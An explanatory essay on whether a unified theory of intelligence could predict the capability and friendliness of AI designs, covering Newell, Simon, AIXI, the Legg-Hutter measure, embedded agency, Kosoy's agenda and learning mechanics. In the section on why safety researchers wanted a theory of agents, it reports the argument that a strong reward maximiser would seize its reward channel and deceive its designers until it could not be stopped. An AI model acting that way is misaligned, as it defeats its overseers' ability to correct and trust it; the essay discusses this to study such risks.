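# Unified Theories of Intelligence and Whether One Could Predict Which AI Designs Are Capable and Which Are Friendly

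## What a unified theory of intelligence would have to tell a designer

A unified theory of intelligence would apply to every intelligent system, whether it runs on neurons, silicon or something nobody has built yet. No such theory is widely accepted today. Psychologists have wanted one because their findings did not add up to an account of the mind. Some AI researchers want one so that engineers could work out, before building an AI system, whether it would be intelligent, whether it would be safe, and whether it would keep its goals as it learns and changes. Other researchers think intelligence is too varied for one theory, or that a theory of what a system can do would not predict what it will try to do.

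### Designs, capability and friendliness

Most of today's best-known AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as some text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. It consists of many simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a number on. Engineers choose a *training objective*, a numerical score for how well the network does on an example, and then run an automatic procedure that changes the weights a little at a time to improve the score across a large body of data. For a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the objective at first is to predict the next word.

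After the long first training run, engineers usually train the network further to adapt it to particular tasks or a particular way of answering. This stage is called *post-training*. Rosenbloom's *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories* (2025) gives the example of Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3 trained further on the results of 160 psychological experiments. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 finds that gains in capability come increasingly from post-training.

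The *architecture* of a network is how its units connect and where information can flow. A transformer, the architecture of most language models, can draw directly on all the earlier words as it processes each word. A recurrent network takes in one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. The *design* of a system is everything the builder chooses: architecture, training objective, data, training procedure and scale.

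The difference matters because an architecture by itself does very little. Rosenbloom separates a mind's fixed architecture from its "variable content", which in a neural network means the weights, and points out that without this content there is hardly any behaviour to compare. Yet nobody chooses a trained network's weights directly, because training produces them from the rest of the design. To be useful to a designer, a theory therefore has to predict the finished system's behaviour from the designer's choices, without running the training.

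*Capability* is how well a system achieves goals or performs tasks, whatever the goals are, so a program that reliably steals from bank accounts is capable. *Friendliness* means that a system has goals that are good for people and acts on them. Most researchers now use "alignment" to mean much the same thing. *Value preservation* means that a system's goals stay the same while it learns, modifies itself or builds successors. It is separate from both, since a system could start out friendly and later change its goals, or keep bad goals throughout.

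Suppose a company can afford one large training run and has two designs to choose from. It knows the architecture, data, objective and amount of computation for each. From these alone, the theory would have to predict how capable each system will be, and at what. It would also have to predict what each system will pursue, including in situations absent from its training data. How a trained system behaves on such new inputs is called its *generalisation*. Both predictions would need a degree of confidence, because a 60% probability that a system is friendly and a 99.99% probability would justify different decisions.

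### A measure, a law and a ranking of unbuilt designs

People use the phrase "theory of intelligence" for at least three things, and only one of them would meet this demand.

Some theories are definitions, or measures. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, discuss the best-known one, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. Legg and Hutter take intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they write the intelligence of an agent $\pi$ as

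$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E} w_\mu V_\mu^{\pi}$$

Here $E$ is the set of all environments, $V_\mu^{\pi}$ is how well the agent does in environment $\mu$, and $w_\mu$ is that environment's weight in the total. The result is one number per agent, so any two agents can be compared. But computing it requires already knowing how the agent does in each environment, which is what the designer wanted to find out. Someone also has to choose the weights, and a different choice may reverse the ranking of two agents.

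Other theories are laws that predict performance. Rosenbloom uses Newton's law of gravitation, $F=Gm_1m_2/r^2$, as an example. Even without filling in any values, we can infer from it that larger masses and shorter distances mean a stronger pull. The nearest thing in AI is a *scaling law*, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data or the computation used to train it. A scaling law can make predictions about systems that nobody has trained yet, but only within the family of designs that supplied the measurements. To compare that family with a new one, engineers first have to train some small members of the new one.

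The company in the example needs a theory that ranks unbuilt designs, including kinds nobody has tried, by both capability and friendliness. A measure would help to state such a ranking, and laws might be part of the theory, but neither is such a theory on its own. Much of the disagreement over whether a unified theory is possible comes from people having different items on this list in mind.

### From Newell's complaint to Friendly AI

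The wish for unification is older than modern neural networks. In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, Allen Newell, a computer scientist and psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, commented on the papers of a psychology symposium (Newell, 1973). He admired the papers but doubted that they would ever form a coherent whole. He listed 59 experimental phenomena that psychologists were investigating, from chess players' perception to the moon illusion, and 24 either-or questions they used to try to explain them, such as nature versus nurture or serial versus parallel processing. He complained that these questions never got settled. One effect, about how people report sounds that reach both ears at once, had prompted hundreds of papers in 18 years, and Newell was confident that a new explanation, just published in *Science*, would not settle the matter either.

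Newell wrote that predicting what a person will do requires knowing the person's goals, the structure of the task, and the fixed structure of the person's processing mechanisms. From these one can work out which methods the person could use, and then predict the behaviour from the method. If the method is unknown, prediction fails, because the same person can do the same task in radically different ways. The designer of a neural network is in a worse position than Newell's psychologist. The designer knows the mechanisms, having chosen them, but has to predict the goals, which Newell said one must know beforehand.

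One remedy Newell proposed was to write a single program that would take the instructions for many different laboratory tasks and carry them all out. Mind Hacks' *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015) traces Soar, the general problem-solving system he worked on until his death in 1992, to this idea. Soar was central to his book *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990). A passage from the book in Carnegie Mellon University's *Mind Matters* (1992), the booklet of a symposium in his honour, says that theories explaining all of human cognition by one set of mechanisms working together had not arrived but were "within reach". Newell's own summary of the book, *Précis of Unified theories of cognition* (1992), applies Soar to typing, memory, logic puzzles, language and child development. He offered Soar as an example of a unified theory, and thought the field needed several attempts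 before it could settle on one.

A 2020 survey cited in *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts* (2025) found about 50 active cognitive architectures, the programs that implement unified theories of cognition. This number does not quite refute Newell's approach, since he had asked for many candidates, and there has been some convergence. Rosenbloom describes a "Common Model of Cognition", a consensus about what a humanlike architecture must contain, whose predictions about connections between brain circuits beat those of standard models from neuroscience. But no single theory has won general acceptance. *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995) found a difficulty in the method, which it called the problem of irrelevant specification. A running program needs many details that the theory behind it does not specify, so when the program matches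 human data, it is hard to know whether the theory or those details explain the match.

There is also a newer dispute about what counts as unification. Centaur covers a very wide range of experiments with one model, which looks like what Newell wanted. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) disputes this, arguing that Newell's programme meant combining mechanisms into a better account of how behaviour arises, and that matching behaviour meets only half of that requirement. This matters to a designer because a model that fits past behaviour without the right mechanism gives no particular reason to trust its predictions about a system unlike those it was fitted to.

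Herbert Simon, Newell's long-time collaborator, argued instead that AI is an empirical science and that its programs are its theories (Simon 1995, in *Artificial intelligence*). The Logic Theorist, an early program that he and Newell worked on, embodied the theory that solving problems takes a system that manipulates symbols and searches by rules of thumb. Simon held that coding the same verbal theory in two ways produces two theories, which behave differently when they run. "The moment of truth is a running program," he wrote. In the abstract of a conference talk, Simon (1993) had compared AI to molecular biology and geophysics, denied that it had any "Three Laws of Motion", and warned that too much formal theory too early would stifle it.

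If Simon was right, the designer's demand is close to hopeless, because the knowledge comes only from running the system. But his evidence came from some 35 years of mostly hand-written programs. As Rosenbloom observes, a relatively small number of general equations describe the architectures of neural networks, unlike those of many older programs. The weights that training produces have no such order, except as a side effect. So there may be simple laws about how networks train, but much less regularity in what an individual network has learned.

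Neither man's programme addressed how to make a machine's goals good. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a long document from the non-profit Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), treated this as a design problem. It set out to describe the design features and cognitive architecture that a benevolent AI would need, including an AI that rewrites itself. Yudkowsky applied the term "Friendly AI" to systems that make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and to all more advanced systems. This ruled out designs that were safe only because the system was not very intelligent or believed something false.

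Yudkowsky defined friendliness by outward behaviour, as roughly what a human would call friendly. He acknowledged that this left much open, writing that if you ask twenty futurists what it means, you get twenty answers. He attributed part of the disagreement to questions of fact. In his example, two political parties fight over whether cars should drive on the left or the right, though both want fewer accidents. A friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and use that one. But some disputes about values can't be settled this way, and for those somebody would still have to say which goals are friendly, even with a theory that predicts a system's goals perfectly.

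### Realism and pluralism about intelligence

The argument over unification stems from a disagreement about what intelligence is. Oldenburg and colleagues describe two positions that AI researchers often hold without stating them. Each consists of three claims.

| | Intelligence realism | Intelligence pluralism |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological: what intelligence is | One universal computational process, in all systems | Many processes with no common measure |
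| Epistemological: how we can know it | Science can discover the process | We can understand each process only in its own ecological and evolutionary context |
| Methodological: how to compare systems | Rank them by how closely they approximate the process | Comparisons between systems are impossible or meaningless |

Pluralists and realists disagree about what desert ants show. The ants find their way home by keeping a tally of the directions and distances they have travelled, which works in a featureless desert but would fail badly in a forest, where landmarks work better. Pluralists conclude that a method can only be best for a particular place. Realists reply that ants and humans are solving the same abstract problem, finding a good path under uncertainty, by different means. Oldenburg and colleagues give the pluralist answer that this "problem" exists only in a human observer's description.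 A theory could still be both general and useful to a designer if it took the environment as one of its inputs and gave the tally for deserts and landmarks for forests. The pluralists' stronger claim is that no single theory can do this across all kinds of system.

Pluralism also has an awkward consequence, which Oldenburg and colleagues accept. If every strategy that works in its niche counts as intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word is uninformative. They suggest that a pluralist should ask about other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents. A designer would want to know this with or without a theory of intelligence.

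The positions are ends of a spectrum, and people mix them. A researcher may believe that there is one universal process and still test systems subject by subject, because no good universal test exists yet. Another may believe in many kinds of intelligence and still try to reduce each to its component algorithms. Realism does not guarantee the theory a designer needs, because intelligence could be a single quantity that nobody can calculate from a system's design.

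Oldenburg and colleagues also argue that more data will not settle all the disputes between the two camps, because they interpret the same data in opposite ways. Realists take smooth scaling laws as a sign that models are converging on general intelligence, while pluralists think they show that engineers have become good at optimising for their own tests. When a model fails at planning, realists see a missing part and pluralists see a difference in kind. The main pair of examples is a little unfair, since it sets a 2023 paper that described early general intelligence in OpenAI's GPT-4 against a 2021 essay by Melanie Mitchell, written before that model came out. But some of these disputes look open to evidence. For example, certain abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, and critics attribute the jump to tests that score answers only as pass or fail. Researchers can check this by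 scoring the same answers with partial credit and seeing whether the jump goes away. Predictions that researchers write down before a system exists are better still, because they leave less room for reinterpretation.

There are four main answers to whether anyone could predict the capability and friendliness of all AI designs. The first is that the predictions could rest on a single mathematical theory of ideal agents, similar to AIXI, Hutter's definition of an agent with unlimited computing power. The second is that the theory could be empirical, made up of laws about how networks learn that researchers establish by experiment, as physicists do. The third is that there will be many separate theories, each covering one kind of system, and no general theory. The fourth is that a theory might predict the capability of every design but not its friendliness, because two equally capable systems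 can have very different goals.

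## The case for one mathematical theory of ideal agents

Researchers who expect a single mathematical theory of intelligence usually start from AIXI, an agent that Marcus Hutter first described in 2000 and nobody could ever build. AIXI has unlimited computing power, so its definition can leave out the shortcuts that real systems need and include only what a perfect learner and planner would do. These researchers hope that every capable system, whatever its architecture, approximates this ideal or some corrected version of it. Designers could then use theorems about the ideal to learn something about systems that do not exist yet.

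### How AIXI chooses an action

On each turn, AIXI takes an action, and its environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. AIXI starts with no specific information about the environment, and its only goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) illustrates this set-up with a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and wins both coins if the guess is correct. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. A good player will eventually notice if the coins are biased and guess differently.

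AIXI's procedure has four steps:

1. Consider every environment that a computer program could simulate. Random environments count too, as long as a program can calculate the probabilities.
2. Give each environment a starting probability, or *prior*, that favours simple ones. The complexity $K$ of an environment is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and the prior is proportional to $2^{-K}$, so each extra bit halves it.
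3. After each turn, multiply the probability of each environment by the probability it gave to what just happened, then rescale so that the total is one. This is Bayes' rule.
4. For each possible action, calculate the expected total reward over all the environments and all the ways the future could go, assuming good choices later on. Take the action with the highest total.

Suppose the coin game has only two possible environments, one where the coins are fair and one where they always land heads. The shortest program for the second is three bits longer, so AIXI starts with odds of 8 to 1 on fair coins. Guessing one head has an expected reward of 0.44 and guessing two heads has 0.33, so AIXI guesses one. Then both coins land heads. Fair coins do this a quarter of the time and the trick coins always do, so the odds on fair coins fall to 2 to 1. Guessing one head now has an expected reward of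 0.33 and guessing two has 0.5, so AIXI switches to guessing two after a single toss.

The coins land the same way whatever the player guesses, so AIXI doesn't have to plan, but in other environments it does. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where an agent gets a small reward for resting at the bottom. Climbing earns nothing, but on the next turn the agent slides down and gets sixteen times the reward for resting. An agent that considers only the next reward never climbs, whereas AIXI would. AIXI also needs no separate rule for exploring. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that an action which reduces AIXI's uncertainty can raise the rewards it expects later, so AIXI explores when that gain seems to outweigh the reward it gives up, and then stops.

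AIXI starts out with only a preference for simple environments, so a great deal depends on that preference. Legg and Hutter defend it with a question from intelligence tests. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a longer formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter call it rational to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, a principle known as Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by how well a system makes decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

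### One number for every agent

Legg and Hutter use the same weights to measure intelligence. In the formula for their measure, they set the weight of each environment to $2^{-K}$:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^{\pi}$$

The agent's score in each environment, $V_\mu^\pi$, is its expected total reward, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. By this measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue is less intelligent than a basic program that keeps a table of which action has led to reward after each observation, because Deep Blue is excellent in one fairly complex environment and useless in a great many simple ones.

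AIXI gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure by definition. The measure is an agent's expected reward under the weights $2^{-K}$, which is the quantity AIXI is defined to maximise. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the measure came from an earlier ordering of agents, which Hutter had built to reflect AIXI's equations. AIXI's score is therefore not independent evidence that AIXI is what we should mean by an intelligent agent.

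Setting the weights to $2^{-K}$ does not fix them completely, because the length of a program depends on the machine it is written for. Legg and Hutter therefore have to pick a *reference machine*, a universal computer that runs all the programs, which is much like picking a programming language. Suppose there are only two environments, A and B, and an agent P scores 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B. On one reference machine A has $K=2$ and B has $K=4$, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/16, and P's total is $0.25\times0.9+0.0625\times0.1\approx0.231$. Another machine may swap the two complexities, which would lower P's total to $0.0625\times0.9+0.25\times0.1\approx0.081$.

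| Agent | Score in A | Score in B | Total when A is simpler | Total when B is simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.231 | 0.081 |
| Q | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.188 | 0.281 |

P is more intelligent than Q on the first machine and less intelligent on the second, although both agents behave the same way in both cases. Legg and Hutter knew about this problem but expected it to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided that everyone uses simple reference machines.

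### Priors that make AIXI fail

They had some reason for optimism. A new reference machine can imitate the old one by running a suitable program, so switching machines never increases $K$ by more than the length of that program. This bound is enough if you only want to predict a sequence of symbols, because a bad choice of machine adds a fixed number of mistakes, after which the predictions are as good as they would have been with a better machine.

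Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that no such guarantee holds for an agent that acts. They showed how to make AIXI follow almost any fixed policy, such as doing nothing, by choosing the right reference machine. For example, the machine can give a 99% prior to a world that behaves normally while the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever once the agent does anything else. As long as AIXI does nothing, it would observe the same things in this world as in an ordinary one, so no observation can lower the 99%. Doing anything else has an expected value below 0.01, because it can bring reward only if AIXI is in an ordinary world. AIXI therefore keeps doing nothing as long as it expects a value above 0.01 from doing so.

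The rigged machine doesn't have to be very different from a normal one. In this example, ordinary programs need at most seven extra bits to run on it.

As a result, some versions of AIXI score as close as you like to the lowest possible intelligence on a normal machine. And for any policy that a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, there is a machine on which that policy scores almost as high as AIXI. In a game that rewards correct guesses of the next binary digit, the right threat can make AIXI stick to a policy that gets only a third of them right, when tossing a coin would get half.

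Hutter had proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other agent can do better in one environment without doing worse in another. Leike and Hutter also proved that every policy has this property, so it is not a reason to prefer AIXI. For any policy, some environment rewards it and punishes its rivals.

Leike and Hutter agree that the rigged machines are unnatural, but nobody has managed to define a natural one. They describe how Markus Müller tried to derive one objective weighting of all universal machines from how easily they simulate one another, and found that none exists. Another idea is to make AIXI explore more than it would choose to. Tor Lattimore designed an agent like this, and over time its average reward approaches the best still available to it, whatever the reference machine. However, it has to take exploratory actions that it expects to be extremely harmful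 or dangerous, and it counts as successful even if it falls into a trap, as long as it then does as well as it can there. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of machine.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rank unbuilt designs, because the ranking would be only as good as the weights. It seems natural to weight environments by how likely the system is to meet them on Earth. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) illustrates this with self-driving cars. AIXI would start out with no knowledge of roads, so you wouldn't want to ride in a car it was driving, even though Google's driving software would do worse than AIXI at almost everything else. But the theory would then have to include a description of Earth's environments, and Genewein and colleagues warn that restricting it like this means adding strong assumptions.

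### How close a computer could get

AIXI is also uncomputable, meaning that no program can calculate what it would do. The main reason is that no program can find $K$ for every environment. An uncomputable ideal might still be useful, because a program might get closer and closer to it. A problem is *limit computable* if a program can give an answer, keep revising it, and eventually settle on the right one, even if nobody can tell when it has done so. Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) argues that any ideal of a perfect agent should at least be limit computable, and proves that AIXI is not. It also shows that a version of AIXI is limit computable if the agent's expected reward only has to be within some small margin of the best possible.

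AIXI is a long way from a practical method. Genewein and colleagues write that some algorithms approximate it and improve with more computing power, but that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for steady gains. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure is also far from practical. They suggested testing agents on a large random sample of short programs instead of on all environments. Legg and Veness (2011) set out to build such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and said that doing so was not straightforward.

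### Why safety researchers wanted a theory of agents

The best-known argument that AI safety needs a mathematical theory of ideal agents comes from MIRI. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) worried about relying on tests, because a system more intelligent than people might behave well in every test and then find a strategy its designers had never imagined. They gave a small example from 2002, when Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. If Bird and Layzell had run the search in a simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant, it would not have found this solution, and nobody would have learned that it was possible.

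Soares and Fallenstein wanted designers to know exactly what problem a system is meant to solve, and why they should expect that particular system to solve it. The second question can't be answered until the system exists, but they thought work on the first could start at once. They wanted a foundation for intelligence in general like the one Claude Shannon gave computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows by necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal player that follows the tree of all possible moves to the end and works backwards from the results. No computer can search the whole tree, but without the idea of it, it would be hard to justify confidence in the rules of thumb that practical chess programs use.

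They admitted that in many fields working technology came before the theory, but they claimed that this order is too dangerous when mistakes could put lives at risk.

Soares and Fallenstein thought the Legg-Hutter measure was the right kind of measure but gave high scores to the wrong agents. It scores agents by the rewards they receive through their observations. An agent that is very good at maximising these rewards is likely to seize control of the channel that delivers them, instead of changing the world as its designers wanted. Punishing the agent for this would only give it a reason to deceive its designers until nobody could stop it. A better measure would score agents on what actually happens in the world, but this is hard to specify even for a simple goal such as making diamond. We can define diamond as an arrangement of carbon atoms, but if the agent's model of the world is a program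 that simulates quantum physics, we also need a way to identify which parts of that program represent carbon atoms.

AIXI also stands outside the world it is learning about. It considers only computable environments and is itself uncomputable, so none of those environments contains AIXI. It can't represent the possibility that an action will damage its own hardware, or that the world contains another AIXI. A real AI system is a physical part of the world it has to model. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) made "embedded agency" the usual name for the study of such agents. An embedded agent has to model a world much larger than itself, and to choose between actions when its own choice is part of what it is predicting. It may also have to trust successors more intelligent than itself, and prevent its own parts from pursuing different goals.

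Hutter has since worked on these criticisms. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, try to state AIXI's failures precisely and prove that they occur, focusing on a variant that predicts its own actions together with its observations. Genewein and colleagues point to a 2025 extension of the theory by Meulemans and others, in which an agent can treat itself as part of the environment and reason about other agents like itself. Parts of the theory can therefore be repaired, but the repairs create different versions, so anyone who cites the theory has to say which version they mean.

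### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher with a degree in mathematics and a background in software, has the most detailed plan for making the repairs. In an interview with Will Petillo, she describes an agent as a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world it is part of, and uses them to make long-term plans. She wants to turn this into an exact definition and study what follows from it. She calls her programme the learning-theoretic agenda because it relies on learning theory, the mathematical study of how much data a learner needs and how certain its conclusions can be.

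Kosoy thinks alignment needs such a theory, partly because researchers can't tell from experiments alone how far their results will hold for new architectures or much larger systems. With a theory, they could model an AI design mathematically and prove that it is aligned in that model. The real system might still be misaligned if the model's assumptions are false of it. She compares this to a provably secure protocol, which doesn't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password. But a list of assumptions is easier to check than a long chain of informal reasoning in which any step might contain a mistake.

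Kosoy told Petillo that she wants the theory to cover all agents, because today's algorithms may not be the ones that lead to dangerous AI. She also wants it to cover humans, so that it can describe exactly what it would mean for a machine to learn a person's values. She does not build on the theory of neural networks because little of it exists yet. She says the mathematics of some older learning methods is more or less complete, but nobody has a good explanation of why neural networks work as well as they do.

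Her main complaint about AIXI is that it is only optimal on average. It does best over a huge collection of imaginary worlds, and we live in one world. She wants guarantees that hold in each world separately, and the usual form for these is a *regret bound*. Regret is the difference between what the agent earned and what it would have earned if it had known the true environment from the start:

$$R(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^{*}-r_t\right)$$

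Here $r_t$ is the agent's reward on turn $t$ and $r_t^*$ is the reward of the best policy for that environment. A regret bound is an upper limit on $R(T)$ that holds for every environment in some class. Suppose the limit is $10\sqrt{T}$. The agent has then lost at most 1,000 units of reward after 10,000 turns, or 0.1 per turn, and at most 10,000 units after a million turns, or 0.01 per turn. It may do badly at first, but it is certain to learn, and the bound limits how long learning can take. Such a guarantee would be far more useful to a designer than an average, as long as the real world belonged to the class.

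Kosoy lists several reasons why AIXI has no such bound. One is that some mistakes are permanent. An agent might have to choose between two doors, with no way back from either. If the left door leads to a good place and the right door to a bad one in one environment, and the reverse is true in another, no agent can be sure of low regret in both. Another reason is that some simple environments take very long to learn. If the only reward comes from typing in a 40-digit binary password, the agent has about a trillion possibilities to try, although a very short program describes the whole environment. A third is that a real agent can't hold an exact model of the world in its memory, so the truth will not be among its hypotheses.

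Her best-known idea, infra-Bayesianism, addresses the third of these. The agent's beliefs are sets of probability distributions, and it looks for the policy with the best guaranteed result across a whole set. This allows a hypothesis to describe only part of the world. Kosoy reports a rule for updating such beliefs that never makes the agent regret its earlier plans, and a way to represent environments that predict the agent's actions. She also reports an analysis of regret for a type of *bandit problem*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options and its choices have no lasting consequences. She plans to extend this to choices that do have lasting consequences. None of these results is about large neural networks.

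She says most of the work remains, though nothing so far has made her doubt the whole approach. That seems fair, because the agenda has produced theorems about agents in general, which a designer would need, but only for environments much simpler than any in which we would worry about an AI system's goals.

### Dewey's doubts and the replies

Daniel Dewey led the work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, a foundation that had given MIRI a grant. In 2017 he published his reservations about the main part of MIRI's agenda, the search for a complete and principled account of how an agent should reason and decide. He agreed that AIXI was unsatisfactory in more or less all the ways MIRI said, and that we should be very worried if nobody could describe what an advanced AI system is doing. But he doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would provide that description.

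His main reason was that he had found no case in which anyone had used a complete set of axioms to predict, explain or fix the behaviour of a real AI system. AIXI was the obvious candidate, but the most he could offer in its favour was that two very accomplished machine learning researchers had told him it inspired their work. He expected a theory good enough for future systems to apply already to some current ones. He also noted that few AI researchers were enthusiastic. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review some of MIRI's papers, and the reviews suggested that the work would do little to reduce the risks.

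These points gave Dewey about a 20% credence that the research, if it reached maturity and there was little other alignment work, would significantly help people to build aligned systems. He lowered this to 10% because he thought it was more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of than to formalise good reasoning. He borrowed an argument for this from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who held that a system doesn't need a perfect model of human values to see that people would object to its killing them. A roughly right model would also lead it to ask people what they want, so that they could correct its remaining errors.

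Soares replied that AIXI had had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field already used, such as penalties for complexity and tree search over possible actions. He thought Shannon, Turing and Bayes were better examples of what basic theory can do. He also denied that MIRI expected anyone to prove an AI system safe or free of bugs. He worried about small early decisions that make a system very hard to align later. He compared them to a choice the designers of the programming language C made in the early 1970s about how to mark the end of a piece of text, which was still causing security holes decades later.

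The reply weakens Dewey's use of AIXI as a test case, but it doesn't give the example he asked for. Bayes and Turing gave engineers concepts, but not a theory that predicts what a design will do. Dewey's forecast about applicability has held up well so far. Genewein and colleagues, who are mostly at Google DeepMind and include Hutter and Legg, write that modern AI arguably owes little to the theory of universal AI. This doesn't show whether Dewey's preferred alternative works. He gave only about a 75% chance that it was the better bet, and he wanted MIRI's research to continue at roughly its existing size in case he was wrong. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has a more basic objection to studying ideal limits, which is part of the case for many theories.

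MIRI has since changed course. Kosoy, whose research it has supported, told Petillo that it had moved to public outreach and trying to influence policy because its staff believe dangerous AI will come too soon for anyone to finish the theory. By her account, they did not decide that the mathematics was wrong or unnecessary. She disagrees about the timing and expects dangerous AI to take several more decades. She also thinks that regulation to slow AI down would only give people more time, and that developing the theory is the best way to use it.

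### The ideal agent as an upper limit

Genewein and colleagues use AIXI more modestly, to consider how far AI could develop beyond human level. They treat the Legg-Hutter measure as a scale with AIXI at the top. A system that outperforms large organisations of experts at nearly everything is higher on the scale than one about as intelligent as a typical person. No computer can reach the top, but ever better systems could keep approaching it. Because AIXI is a learning procedure, a fair comparison is either between AIXI and an architecture with its training method, or between a trained model and an AIXI that has seen the same data. A specialised system may still beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, but as the tests become broader, AIXI eventually does better.

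Genewein and colleagues also use the theory to ask whether today's methods could go much further. Recent work suggests that a very good predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does. A large network trained to predict text from the whole internet looks like a limited version of the universal predictor inside AIXI, and adding planning gives it roughly AIXI's structure. They take this as some support for the view that current methods face no fundamental barrier, but they call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive.

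They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which is not a guide to building a modern engine. The comparison is a little too generous to AIXI. An engineer can calculate the maximum efficiency of a heat engine from two temperatures and see how far a real engine falls short. Nobody can calculate AIXI's score, and it changes with the reference machine, so we can't say how far a given system is from the limit. We also can't use the limit to determine which of two systems is closer to it, or what either would do with its abilities.

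### Free energy and reward

Two other proposals also try to explain intelligence with a single principle. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle holds that anything that keeps itself in existence, from a cell to a brain, behaves as if it were minimising a quantity called free energy:

$$F=\mathrm{KL}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\big]-\ln p(o)$$

Here $o$ is what the system senses, $s$ stands for the hidden causes of its sensations, and $q(s)$ is its current estimate of those causes. The first term is the gap between this estimate and the best possible one. The second term is larger when the sensations are more surprising. The system can reduce $F$ by improving its estimate, which is perception, or by changing what it senses, which is action.

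The other proposal comes from David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, in *Reward is enough* (2021). They suggest that perception, memory, language and other abilities all develop because they help an agent get more reward. A squirrel that only wants nuts still has to recognise trees, remember where it buried them and plan for the winter. If this is right, a good enough learning agent with a simple reward in a rich environment would acquire general intelligence without anybody designing the separate abilities.

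The usual objection to both is that a principle compatible with every design doesn't help you choose between designs. If bacteria and humans both minimise free energy, for example, the principle gives you no reason to prefer one architecture over another. Reward has a similar problem. As Kosoy notes, for any behaviour you can invent a goal that it achieves perfectly, namely behaving in exactly that way.

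Friston accepts that his principle can't be refuted on its own, and compares it to the principle of least action in physics. That principle also predicts nothing until you specify a particular system, yet physicists find it very useful. He and others derive models of particular brain processes from the free energy principle, and those models can be tested and can fail. Silver and his co-authors can answer more directly, because their claim is about what training would produce and could turn out to be false. But they don't guarantee how quickly an agent would learn, which they say depends on the environment, the learning algorithm and the assumptions built into it. A designer would still need another way to choose the learning algorithm.

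## The case for an empirical theory of how networks learn

Hutter and Kosoy start from a perfect learner and have proved little about neural networks. Other researchers start from the networks themselves, which they can train in large numbers and measure in every detail. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that this work is already producing a theory of deep learning, which is the training of neural networks with many layers of units, each layer feeding the next. The fourteen co-authors call the theory *learning mechanics*, after classical and statistical mechanics in physics. Herbert Simon denied in 1993 that AI had any laws of motion, but Jamie Simon and his co-authors think we already have the equations of motion for neural networks and only need to work out their consequences.

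### What learning mechanics would predict

In physics, forces move an object through space. In deep learning, the training procedure moves a network through the space of all its possible weights, one step at a time:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is all the weights after $t$ steps, and $L$ is the *loss*, the network's average error on its training data. The gradient $\nabla L$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves the weights the opposite way, and the *learning rate* $\eta$ sets how far. Engineers choose everything in this equation, and they can record every weight at every step. Simon and colleagues therefore think the main obstacle is complexity, since billions of weights affect one another and nobody has a simple description of data such as human language.

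Simon and colleagues think learning mechanics would predict averages and totals rather than individual weights, much as a physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. It would predict how fast the loss falls, roughly what kind of internal representation the network forms, and how well it performs in the end. They want accurate predictions of the typical case, whereas Kosoy wants guarantees that hold in the worst case. They hope that a mature theory would greatly reduce the trial and error in choosing a network's settings, help engineers design datasets, and give AI safety work a rigorous foundation. They admit that engineers still train networks by methods found largely through trial and error, and that theory has little part in their daily work.

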